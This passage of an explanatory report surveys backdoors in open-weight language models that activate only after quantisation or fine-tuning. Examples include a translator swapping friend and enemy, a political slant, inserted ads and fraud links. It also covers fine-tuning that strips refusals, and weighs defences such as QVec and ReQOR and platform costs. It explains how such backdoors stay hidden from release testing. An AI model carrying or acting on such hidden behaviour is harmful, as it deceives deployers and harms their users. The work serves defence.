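An attacker who uploads a model to a public hub doesn't know which quantisation format each user will choose. To test how much this matters, Dardini and colleagues built backdoors for INT8, an 8-bit format, and then quantised the same models in three 4-bit formats, INT4, FP4 and NF4. Values are evenly spaced in INT4 and unevenly spaced in FP4 and NF4. NF4 has more of them near zero, where most weights lie.

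Two of the models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian, and the backdoor swapped friend and enemy. Neither model made this swap at 16 bits. The table shows how often they made it after quantisation.

| Format the user chose | NLLB-200 (1.3 billion parameters) | M2M100 (1.2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| INT8, which the attacker had planned for | 84% | 86% |
| NF4 | 46% | 5% |
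| FP4 | 5% | 6% |
| INT4 | 5% | 6% |

In NLLB-200, the backdoor appeared nine times as often in NF4 as in FP4, although both formats use four bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether it survives. The FP4 and INT4 results are identical to every reported digit for all the models in the study, so the two tests may have used the same quantiser by mistake.

The other two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, analysed political texts, and their backdoor added a right-wing slant. Dardini and colleagues measured the slant with a ratio that equals 1 for a neutral model. For Llama it was 1.29 in INT8 and 0.88 in NF4. Dividing the second number by the first suggests that 68% of the attack carried over, but 0.88 is on the other side of neutral, so none of it did. The correct comparison measures each ratio's distance above 1:

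share carried over = max(0, ratio in the new format − 1) ÷ (ratio in the planned format − 1)

By this measure, nothing carried over to NF4 in either model, and at most 8% carried over to the other formats.

These rates come from single runs on models with about a billion parameters, and the military messages were synthetic. In another experiment in the same paper, the INT8 backdoor in NLLB-200 worked only 56% of the time, which may show how much the results vary from run to run. The attacked translators also lost five or six points on a standard quality score at full precision, enough for a careful tester to notice. But the attack can be improved, since one variation raised NLLB-200's rate in NF4 from 46% to 72% without lowering the measured translation quality.

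A user can't rely on a quantisation format the attacker didn't expect for protection, and the redistributor can't test one 4-bit version of Larkspur and assume the others behave the same.

### Adding noise and changing the rounding

The attack depends on weights rounding as the attacker planned, so most defences try to make some of them round differently. The simplest adds a small random number to every weight before quantisation. On a grid with a step of 0.1, noise with a typical size of 0.02 makes a weight of 0.06 round to 0 instead of 0.1 about 31% of the time. A weight of 0.10, in the middle of the range that rounds to 0.1, rounds differently only about 1% of the time.

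Egashira and colleagues found that noise also works on GGUF formats, but the right amount depends on the model. Noise with a typical size of 0.001 was best for Qwen2.5-3B. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 made the model noticeably worse. They chose these levels by trying several and measuring how well the attack still worked.

GrayShield overwrites low-order bits to erase hidden payloads, which may also disrupt these backdoors, as adding noise can. It keeps four mantissa bits, so it can move a weight of 0.04 by up to 0.002, about the size of noise that works. Its developers didn't test it against these backdoors.

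Other methods change only selected weights. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents one for image classifiers that rounds some weights to the farther grid value. In model A, rounding 0.06 down to 0 gives a total of 0.2, below the threshold for fraud.

*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models with a method called QuantGuard, which learns how to round each weight. Training favours reversing the roundings that cause large errors while keeping the model's weights and its answers to ordinary text close to the originals. Zheng and colleagues report that QuantGuard reduced attack success to about the level of a clean model in tests on six models and three formats. FlipGuard, from the same group, modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors.

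### Pushing back against the shift

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a method called QVec. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. Quantise the model and calculate how far each weight moved: δ = Q(W) − W.
2. Move the original weights a little in the opposite direction: W′ = W − αδ.
3. Quantise W′.

With α = 0.3, model A's weights become 0.048, 0.061 and 0.074. These round to 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the fraud disappears.

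QVec also makes quantisation less accurate. On a fixed, even grid, it moves a weight at distance r from its nearest grid value to a distance of 1.3r. If 1.3r is more than half a step, the weight rounds to the farther of its two neighbouring grid values. If weights are spread evenly within their rounding ranges, this happens to about 23% of them, whether or not they have anything to do with a backdoor.

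In tests on Gemma 2B in NF4, QVec cut the share of answers containing the attacker's keyword from 89.3% to 0.07%, the same rate as at full precision. The model's MMLU score fell from 38.9 to 31.9. On a backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests, QVec cut refusals in FP4 from 61% to 10%, compared with about 2% at full precision.

Choosing α for QVec requires trigger samples, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as needing none. Their procedure tries several values, discards those that reduce accuracy too much, and picks the one with the lowest attack success among the rest. The redistributor can't take that last step, because it can't measure Larkspur's attack success. It can use accuracy to rule out values of α that are too large, but it can't tell whether the remaining values are large enough to stop the attack. If every value reduces accuracy too much, the procedure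 sets α to zero and leaves the model undefended, as happened in one of the tests on image classifiers.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) identifies the same problem in two other defences. The amount of noise and the share of weights that FlipGuard changes were also chosen by looking at attack success. QuantGuard doesn't need to know attack success, but it does need training.

### How ReQOR repairs a module

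ReQOR leaves the quantised weights alone and adds a small correction to what they compute. It corrects each module separately. A module here is one weight matrix, which turns an input x into an output. The quantised module gives a slightly different output from the full-precision one, and ReQOR measures the difference on the same input:

c(x) = full-precision output for x − quantised output for x

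Errors build up as text passes through a model, so comparing two complete runs would mix, for example, the tenth layer's error with those of the first nine. ReQOR avoids this by taking x from the quantised model's run and feeding it to both versions of the module, which isolates the error that this module adds.

The method then has four steps:

1. Run the quantised model on 50 ordinary prompts, generating up to 16 tokens for each, and record c(x) for every module at every position.
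2. For each module, stack these differences as the rows of a matrix C.
3. Find the directions in which the differences are largest overall. These are the leading right singular vectors of C, and they form the columns of a matrix B.
4. Restore the full-precision output along those directions and leave the rest as it is.

In symbols, the repaired module computes:

repaired output = quantised output + B Bᵀ c(x)

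Suppose a module's output has two numbers, and the recorded differences are (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.3, −0.4). They all lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so B contains only that direction. For a new input, the quantised module outputs (1.0, 1.0) and the full-precision one outputs (1.5, 1.0), a difference of (0.5, 0). The part of this difference along (0.6, 0.8) has length 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. ReQOR moves the output towards the full-precision one along that direction only, adding 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.18, 0.24), so the repaired output is (1.18, 1.24).

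The user doesn't need the full-precision model to run the repaired one. If the module has no constant term, c(x) is just the difference between the two weight matrices multiplied by x, so:

B Bᵀ c(x) = B [Bᵀ (W_full − W_quantised)] x

The defender calculates the bracketed term once. The user then runs this term and B, two thin matrices like those in a LoRA adapter, alongside the quantised model.

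With this construction, the repaired output of a module exactly matches the full-precision output along the chosen directions for every possible input. This doesn't prove that the whole model is free of the backdoor, because the malicious behaviour may depend on other directions. Removal of the backdoor from the whole model has only been measured empirically.

### What ReQOR achieved

Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, quantised to INT8, NF4 and FP4. They used the 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues, one from *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), and a third called ACL. Each attack planted three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's, refusing ordinary requests, and answering harmful ones.

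On Qwen2.5-3B, the 2024 attack made the quantised model answer 82% of harmful requests. ReQOR reduced this to zero. It also recovered some of the accuracy that quantisation normally loses, raising the model's MMLU score, averaged over all the attacks, from 60.7 to 63.7. The full-precision score was 64.4.

Those figures come from the full version of ReQOR, which restores every direction it found. It increased average model memory by 74%, from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes, which cancels much of the benefit of quantising. A smaller version restores only 32 directions per module and needs 2.90 gibibytes, about 3.2% more than the unrepaired model. On Qwen2.5-3B, it also cut the 82% to zero, with an MMLU score of 62.4.

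The next table compares the defences. The second column gives each defence's worst result across the 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, averaged over formats. The last column covers the newer attack from *Widening the Gap*, which Seo and colleagues tested separately on a few models.

| Defence | Highest remaining attack success | MMLU on Qwen2.5-3B | Average success of the newer attack |
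|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60.7 | 68% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 11% | 60.2 | 59% |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 48% | 61.8 | – |
| QVec | 6% | 55.2 | 66% |
| QuantGuard | 63% | 61.1 | 69% |
| FlipGuard | 33% | 57.9 | – |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 12% | 62.4 | 7% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 11% | 63.7 | 0.3% |

ReQOR's main advantage against the three older attacks is that it damages the model less. QVec had the best worst-case result, and QuantGuard's 63% was an exception, since most of the figures were tiny. Seo and colleagues fixed every method's settings in advance, so QVec did well without anyone tuning it to the attack, though it lowered the model's MMLU score by more than five points.

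The methods' results differ much more clearly on the newer attack, which inserts a few very large weights. These make the quantisation grid so coarse that other weights round to zero. QuantGuard can choose between neighbouring grid values, but both may be far from the original weight. ReQOR takes its corrections from the full-precision model, so it isn't limited to the grid.

Choosing the right directions is essential. In three test cases, restoring the 32 largest directions stopped the backdoor completely, while restoring 32 random ones left attack success at 64%, 12% and 85%. Restoring accuracy isn't enough either. A similar method designed only to reduce quantisation errors raised Qwen2.5-3B's MMLU score to 63.4, but the model still answered 43% of harmful requests under the 2024 attack.

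Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested an attacker who keeps the difference c(x) small on ordinary text. Larkspur could pose this problem even if its uploader had never heard of ReQOR. If the fraud needs both quantisation and a special order number, 50 ordinary prompts probably won't contain that number, and the relevant directions may never show up. It is somewhat encouraging that ReQOR learned from harmless prompts and still stopped models from answering harmful ones, but the tested backdoors needed no special input. ReQOR also treats the full-precision model as correct, so it will preserve any ordinary backdoor that works in Larkspur before quantisation.

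### What a platform can do

A hub could scan a model in every common format. Dardini and colleagues recommend testing the exact version that people will run, which would have exposed the backdoor in all their experiments. They knew what to look for, and a hub that doesn't can partly compensate by comparing the model's outputs before and after quantisation. The redistributor could run 10,000 customer conversations through both the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Larkspur and list every web address that only the 4-bit version wrote. That would reveal a fraud that quantisation alone sets off, but it would probably miss one that also needs the order number.

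Existing backdoor detectors may not work well on quantised models. Pandey and Ye tried five detectors on image classifiers with an ordinary backdoor. Before quantisation, the detectors found the backdoor in only two of ten combinations of detector and dataset (20%). After conversion to INT8, they found it in none, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

The number of versions to scan also grows quickly. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* describes an attack that uses a malicious LoRA adapter with a benign base model and quantiser. The attacker doesn't know which format the user will choose. A hub would have to test each adapter with each quantised version of its base. Even then, users can quantise the model in a format that the hub didn't test.

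The hub could instead publish its own quantised versions and sign their hashes. Users would then run exactly the file the hub tested. The hub could apply a defence such as ReQOR first, and it would control the quantisation software, which some attacks tamper with. Converting to 8 bits also scrambles most payloads hidden in the low-order bits.

Other people could check the hub's conversion by repeating it if the hub published enough information, but such information is rarely published today. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded the software environment that produced the files, so nobody could reproduce them from the published record alone. When they worked out the missing settings for four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly.

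An exact match proves that the quantiser didn't tamper with the model. It doesn't show whether the uploader designed the original weights to misbehave after quantisation, because an honest conversion would reproduce that backdoor. If the hub's tests missed the backdoor, the hub would sign the malicious version. Users could still download the 16-bit file and quantise it themselves.

Finally, the hub could leave the repair to the deployer, who knows which format they will use and so has to repair only one version. If the 3.2% figure held for Larkspur, the repair would add about 110 megabytes to the 3.5-gigabyte file. The real figure may be higher, because 3.2% is an average that includes larger 8-bit models.

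But to build the repair, the deployer needs the 14-gigabyte original and a computer that can run it, which many laptop users don't have. The redistributor could build the repair and ship it with the 4-bit file, if the deployer's software can run the extra matrices. Seo and colleagues' main tests didn't include GGUF formats, which laptop users are most likely to choose. The hub also wouldn't know which deployers had applied the repair, or whether it had worked.

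## Fine-tuning after download

There are only so many common ways to quantise Larkspur, and a patient hub could test them all. Fine-tuning is harder to prepare for, because the new weights depend on the user's own data, which the hub never sees. In the simplest form of training, the weights after t steps are:

W(t) = W(released) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_t)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and each g is the correction computed from one batch of the user's examples. The defender tested only W(released). After the first step, the user has a different model that those tests don't cover and whose hash no longer matches the signed one. A single step rarely changes the model much, but users take thousands of steps.

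A shop that fine-tunes Larkspur on its own conversations might restore a backdoor that the redistributor had removed, or trigger a behaviour that the uploader designed to appear only after fine-tuning. Some users also fine-tune a model specifically to remove its safeguards.

### Removed backdoors that return

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used five published methods to purify backdoored image classifiers until the triggers hardly worked. They then trained the purified classifiers a little further, with five passes through 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Attack success returned to about 82% on average for one of the two leading methods and 85% for the other.

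Enough triggered pictures would plant a backdoor in any classifier, but Min and colleagues used less than 1% as many as the original attack had. That is fewer than 25 if the attack poisoned 5% of 50,000 training pictures. When they gave the same training to classifiers that had never had a backdoor, attack success stayed low. The purified classifiers must therefore have kept something that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

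One kind of purified classifier did hold up. For this one, the defender knew the real trigger and trained on triggered pictures with the correct labels. Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the path between the purified and the backdoored weights:

point on the path = (1 − a) × purified weights + a × backdoored weights

Training with the real trigger moved the model far from its backdoored state, while the other methods left it close enough that a few steps of retraining could bring the backdoor back. Min and colleagues built a defence that pushes the model further away, and it kept attack success low after retraining. But the defence needs a reconstruction of the trigger, which is much harder to get for a language model.

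There is also more direct evidence that something remains. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared how models process triggered inputs internally. For each layer, let S be the similarity between a model's activations and those of the original backdoored model, looking only at the units most involved in the backdoor. Their measure averages this over the layers:

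backdoor remaining = (S of purified model − S of clean model) ÷ (1 − S of clean model)

If S is 0.8 for the purified model and 0.2 for a clean one, the result is 0.75. Purified models kept high values even when attack success was close to zero, and a slightly altered trigger could reactivate the backdoor without any training. A hub can't calculate this value for Larkspur because it would need the trigger and a clean model.

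Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the weights of models that answer questions about pictures (*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*). The backdoor depended on a few directions in ΔW, and removing them cut attack success to zero. Four older defences left at least 93% of the squared size of the weight change along those directions, and some increased it. The paper's method left at most 17%, but it requires the trusted base and a few clean examples.

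These results suggest that many purification methods suppress a backdoor without deleting it. The trigger stops working, but much of the learned mechanism for responding to it remains in the weights. Something similar may happen in language models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from 115 experiments, that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable, so a model might stop acting on a trigger it still recognises.

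None of these experiments trained a purified language model further on only ordinary data, so there is no good evidence that Larkspur's fraud would return if the shop's conversations contain no fraudulent links. The risk is higher if the shop buys conversations from the data broker that supplied the poisoned ones. Two dozen poisoned conversations might be enough to restore the fraud in a purified model, even if they are too few to plant it in a model that was never poisoned.

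### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

An attacker can design a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, much as others have done with quantisation. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes an early version that stays dormant at release, even if someone happens to try the right trigger, and becomes active later without further action by the attacker. Chen, Ding and colleagues point out in *Dormant Backdoor* that research on backdoors usually treats fine-tuning on clean data as a defence.

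*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that this works in language models. The attacker prepares the weights so that the model behaves normally when released but badly after a typical user fine-tunes it. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the user will choose. The table shows the results after 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on four public datasets.

| User's training data | Attacked Phi-2 mentions McDonald's | Normal Llama 3.2 3B answers harmful requests | Attacked Llama 3.2 3B answers harmful requests |
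|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.3% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 22.5% | 92.1% |

At release, the attacked Llama looked slightly safer than the normal one. The normal Llama also became less safe with fine-tuning, and answered 43% of harmful requests after training on programming examples. A model that refuses harmful requests at release can therefore stop refusing them after fine-tuning, even when the uploader and the user are both honest.

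The advertising didn't appear when users trained the model on general instructions, probably because these teach it to give plain answers. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, it appeared in 0.2% to 9% of answers when the user trained only a small adapter, compared with 13% to 44% when the user trained all the weights. The attack also made the models less capable. Phi-2's score on a science test fell from 76 to 67, which a hub might notice if it knew what score to expect. Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters because preparing the weights takes a lot of computation.

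*All-in-One* (2026) extends the finding to Llama 3.1 8B, which is about Larkspur's size. Although the attack wasn't aimed at fine-tuning, the model inserted the attacker's content 71% of the time after 100 steps of training on Wikipedia text, and the rate was still high after 1,500 steps. Training on programming examples didn't trigger this behavior, and nobody has worked out which data reliably will.

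If the uploader had built Larkspur this way, testing the released file for fraud would find nothing, however many test conversations were run, because the released model doesn't commit any. The redistributor could instead fine-tune a copy and test that. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour appears within a few hundred steps, so this takes fairly little compute. They also suggest quantising the model or adding noise to the weights to reveal the behaviour more quickly, and the redistributor is going to quantise Larkspur anyway.

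A trial fine-tuning run can still miss the behaviour. A hub that fine-tuned only on programming examples would have passed the model in *All-in-One*. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version that advertises only if the user has fine-tuned it and the prompt contains a certain word. Most trials would likewise miss a fraud that required both fine-tuning and a special order number. The best time to test is after the real fine-tuning, when only the user can do it.

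Some attacks target the user's data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned model output the examples its user trained it on. For a shop, those examples would be private conversations with customers. The recovered text matched the original more closely as the user increased training from one pass through the data to ten.

### Safeguards built to withstand training

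Larkspur's base model refuses some harmful requests, and anyone who downloads it can train those refusals away. Developers have tried to prevent this with extra training before release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen such defences. Most try to keep harmful training from working. The others let it work but try to make the model useless in the process.

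Many of the defences prepare the model for small changes to its weights or activations. In the version for weights, the developer looks for weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

the largest value of L(θ + δ), for any change δ in the allowed set

L is the model's loss, which is high when it answers harmful requests or does badly on ordinary ones. The aim is for the model to keep refusing after the worst change in the set. Other defences simulate an attack. The developer fine-tunes a copy on harmful examples for a few steps to get weights θ′, then minimises:

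L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

R is a penalty for a bad outcome after the simulated attack, and λ sets how much it counts. In most of these defences, R is high if θ′ has become more harmful, but in the self-destructing kind it is high if θ′ still works well on ordinary tasks.

Both approaches assume an attacker who stops at some point. Suppose a developer has made the refusals survive any change to the weights of size 1 or less, and harmful training moves the weights by 0.01 per step in a steady direction. After 100 steps, the model reaches the edge of the protected region, and the attacker can keep training. The developer could protect a larger region, but must choose its size before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train.

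### What 3,375 steps did

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, using three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps of eight examples. An automatic judge scored the answers to new harmful requests from 0 (no use to the person asking) to 1.

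All 72 runs made the model more harmful than the released version. The harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. The table gives some results at the highest learning rate. General ability is the average score on four ordinary tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | General ability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 45% → 54% |
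| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 57% → 50% |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 46% → 26% |
| VAA, Zephyr | 0.069 at most | 43% → 38% |
| All six defences, Llama 3.1 | 0.515 to 0.527 | – |

An undefended Llama 3.1 reached 0.528 under the same attack, so the defences made almost no difference on that model in the end. The attack on Qwen3 with VAA partly failed, because the model lost nearly half its score on ordinary tests.

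VAA on Zephyr was the only clear success. But the defended Zephyr started at 43% on the ordinary tests, compared with 66% for the undefended one, so users would have received a much weaker model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, with one harmful dataset, and say they don't know whether VAA would withstand a longer attack.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, varied the kind of attack instead of its length. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which had extra defences, and searched through 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test, which excludes attacks that merely wreck the model. Without this rule, the version of Qwen3 8B that looked most harmful had dropped from 59% to 18% on the general test. Even with the rule, at least one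 attack pushed every model's harmfulness score above 0.74.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that current safeguards leave harmful knowledge from pre-training in the model, and that an attacker can elicit it without fine-tuning.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document with two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In the strictest version, they discarded all the flagged documents. In another, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified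 as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on roughly 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after pre-training had typically failed within several hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning data was ordinary Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

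Filtering the training data doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as readily as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage. The tests used multiple-choice and similar questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so they didn't measure whether a model could help someone cause harm. The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which isn't a huge obstacle for an attacker.

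A release-side defender can't use this method because it requires the pre-training data, the training pipeline and enough computing power to retrain the model. The redistributor has none of these for Larkspur. At most, the redistributor could prefer fine-tunes of base models whose developers say they filtered their data, and it would have to trust that claim. Filtering also wouldn't stop the payment fraud, because sending a customer to the wrong web address takes no special knowledge.

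### What a claim of resistance has to include

A useful claim that a model resists fine-tuning has to specify a training budget, a kind of data and a measured threshold, because the same model can resist a weak attack and fail under a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack on Qwen3 8B that used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. The tuning cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 with Booster's default settings to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the tuned version still reached at least 0.82.

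The budget should be in examples or tokens as well as steps, because steps vary in size. A step in the experiments by Zloczower and colleagues covered eight requests and answers, while a step in *Deep Ignorance* covered up to 33,000 tokens. The learning rate also matters, as does whether the user trains all the weights or only an adapter. It also helps to know who ran the tests, because Casper and colleagues noticed that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while the best result in other people's tests was several hundred.

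The kind of data has to be specific because a model can withstand programming examples and fail on Wikipedia text, as in *All-in-One*. The threshold needs a score for the unwanted behaviour and a minimum for general ability, or a ruined model could count as a successful attack. With h and c for these two limits, the claim would be:

in every run tested, with at most T tokens of data of kind D, harmfulness stayed at or below h or general ability fell below c

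For Larkspur, the unwanted behaviour is fraud, so the redistributor might write: "We trained the cleaned model on up to 8,000 ordinary customer-service conversations, at three learning rates. In 10,000 test conversations after each run, the model never sent a customer to an unknown address, and it still answered ordinary questions as well as before." A shop that trains on 50,000 conversations, or on a batch from a data broker, would need to run its own test.

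## Who pays for the defence and who carries the remaining risk

If every shop that downloads Larkspur tests it separately, each pays for much the same work. The redistributor could instead run one careful test before release, but it would pay for protection that mostly benefits others.

### A simple cost model

Let C be the platform's cost of checking and cleaning one version of a model, and c a user's cost of doing a comparable job alone. If D users would otherwise each do it, central defence is cheaper when:

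D × c > C, or D > C ÷ c

By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. Suppose the redistributor runs 10,000 test conversations of 1,000 tokens each, once before cleaning Larkspur and once after, and the cleaning trains it on 10 million tokens:

- running: 2 × 7 billion × 20 million = 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations
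- training: 6 × 7 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

Suppose also that a graphics processor rents for $3 an hour and performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, but a tenth of that when generating replies one token at a time. The whole job then takes about four and a half hours and costs $13.

Staff time costs more than computing. If someone who earns $100 an hour spends two hours choosing the tests and reading the results, C comes to $213. A user who did all this alone would pay the same, so central defence would be cheaper as soon as Larkspur had two users. Most users would probably settle for a lighter check. If that took $20 of each user's time, central defence would be cheaper once there were 11 users. With 1,000 users, the redistributor's $213 would replace $20,000 worth of users' time.

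### Who pays for each method

| Method | Who pays | When | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting low-order bits (GrayShield) | Hub or redistributor | Once per file | About four seconds for a model of Larkspur's size |
| Scanning with forward passes (Microsoft's scanner) | Hub or redistributor | Once per version | 510 generated texts, plus tests of candidate triggers |
| Purification by training (resetting shared channels) | Hub or redistributor | Once per version | Twelve short training runs, then a repair on 200 examples |
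| Reusable library of backdoor directions (ProtoPurify) | Hub, and users of clean models that get worse | Once per architecture, then once per model | Five to ten minutes per model, and 1.6 to 2.6 points of accuracy on two clean models |
| Repair carried at inference (ReQOR) | Redistributor builds it, users run it | Every time the model runs | 3.2% to 74% more memory on average |
| Filtering the training data (*Deep Ignorance*) | Original developer | Before training | Less than 1% of the training compute |

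Filtering is cheap only for the original developer. At the prices above, training the model in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $95,000 in computing, so the filter would add less than $1,000. A hub that wanted the same protection for a finished model would have to pay to train it again. Casper and colleagues note that this filter also removed many harmless documents, so the developer loses some useful text.

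The reusable library costs more at the start and less per model. Training 50 pairs of clean and backdoored models, each on 10 million tokens, would cost a hub about $175. Each upload would then take at most ten minutes and cost at most 50 cents, compared with $10 for a method that trains every model for 200 minutes. The hub would recover the cost of the library after about 20 uploads with the same architecture.

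Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPurify for what they call backdoor defence as a service, in which an owner submits a model for cleaning before deployment. They point out that companies already sell model scanning this way. The owner could then pay instead of the hub, but a $213 fee would discourage a hobbyist more than a fraudster who expects to make thousands. A fraudster could also keep resubmitting a model until its backdoor survived the cleaning.

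ReQOR and local mitigation put part of the cost on whoever runs the model, who can avoid it by leaving the defence out.

### What the simple model leaves out

A hub has many models that hardly anyone downloads. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). At $213 each, checking that many would cost about $43 million. The hub can't tell which models will be popular before release, because nobody has downloaded them yet, and if it waits a month to find out, it will miss the peak in interest. It could allow ten downloads of each new model and block any more until the model has been checked. That would limit early exposure, though a fraudster could upload many copies under different names.

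Fine-tunes and formats multiply the cost. If Larkspur exists in V versions and each needs its own check, central defence is cheaper only when:

D ÷ V > C ÷ c

With 1,000 users and 100 versions, the platform would pay $21,300 to save users $20,000. Sharing work between versions would lower the platform's cost, for example by checking the base model once and then only what each fine-tune changed.

Automating the check removes most of the staff cost but leaves the false alarms. If an hour of review costs $100, then for a clean model:

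C = computing + false-alarm rate × $100

With a 1% false-alarm rate, C is $14, and checking the 200,000 models would cost $2.8 million. Neural Sentinel labelled every clean model in its test as suspicious, so reviewing all its warnings would raise C to $113. At $14 per model, the hub in the earlier example, which scans a million models and finds 90 backdoors, would spend about $156,000 on computing and review for each backdoor found. If a backdoor costs each user $500 on average, this spending is worthwhile only if a typical backdoored model would have had more than about 310 users.

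The model also assumes that users would do the check themselves if the platform didn't. Many wouldn't, just as many still download pickle files when safer formats exist. Suppose 5% of Larkspur's 1,000 users do the check, the chance of a backdoor is 1%, and the loss is again $500 per user. The 50 users who check spend $1,000 between them, and the other 950 face an expected loss of $4,750, which is also part of the cost of leaving the check to users.

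Cleaning has another cost that doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. If it makes the model slightly worse, every user loses something. Let u be the value of that loss to one user, p the chance that the model has a backdoor, r the chance that cleaning removes it, and H the harm it would do to one user. Across all users, cleaning is worthwhile when:

D × u < D × p × r × H, or u < p × r × H

The number of users cancels out, so a model's popularity does not justify a loss of quality. If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, cleaning removes 90% of them and H is $500, cleaning is worthwhile only if the loss of quality costs each user less than 4.5 cents. For a model like Larkspur, with a 1% chance of a backdoor, the limit is $4.50. A hub should therefore clean every upload only with methods that do almost no damage, such as a low-order overwrite that has passed an accuracy test, and reserve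 purification for models it has reason to doubt.

### What the platform gains

The $20,000 that a platform's check saves goes to other people. The platform gets a better reputation and perhaps some paying customers, but it pays for the check and for handling complaints from honest uploaders whose models it flagged. It may never hear about a backdoor it missed. Casper and colleagues observe that such long supply chains, which often cross jurisdictions, make it harder to establish who is accountable for harm.

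The shop that deploys Larkspur doesn't carry the whole risk either. If it skips a check and the fraud works, its customers lose money, even though they didn't choose the model and can't inspect it. The shop may compensate them or lose their business. A commercial publisher has a stronger reason to check than a free hub does, because its customers can identify it and demand compensation.

### Central defence and its dangers

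Central defence makes the most sense for base models. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models support a large share of applications, one unresolved flaw can make many of those applications fail at once. The users of every derivative therefore count towards D. Central defence also protects people who would never have run a check, and a hub can do things that a single user can't, such as building a library of backdoor directions or noticing that five accounts have uploaded nearly the same change.

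However, a failure at the hub can affect everyone who uses it. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, but an intruder who controlled both the scanner and the signing key could distribute a backdoored model with a valid badge.

Even without an intrusion, a single scanner misses the same backdoors for every user. Suppose the hub's scanner misses one backdoor in ten. If ten users each ran a different check that missed half of all backdoors, and the mistakes were unrelated, all ten would miss only one backdoor in 1,024. One user who finds a backdoor can warn the rest. This works only if the checks differ and people report what they find, but it is a good reason for a hub to publish the original files alongside the cleaned ones, provided the originals are safe to open, so that outsiders can keep examining them.

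A hub that blocks models also gains power over what people can publish. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly, so a large hub's own threshold could become the rule in practice. NVIDIA, which agreed to buy Hugging Face, publishes open-weight models, so Hugging Face would be judging models from its owner's competitors. Published criteria and a way to appeal would help. Since most alarms are false when backdoors are rare, a hub should review a flagged model before deciding whether to ban it.

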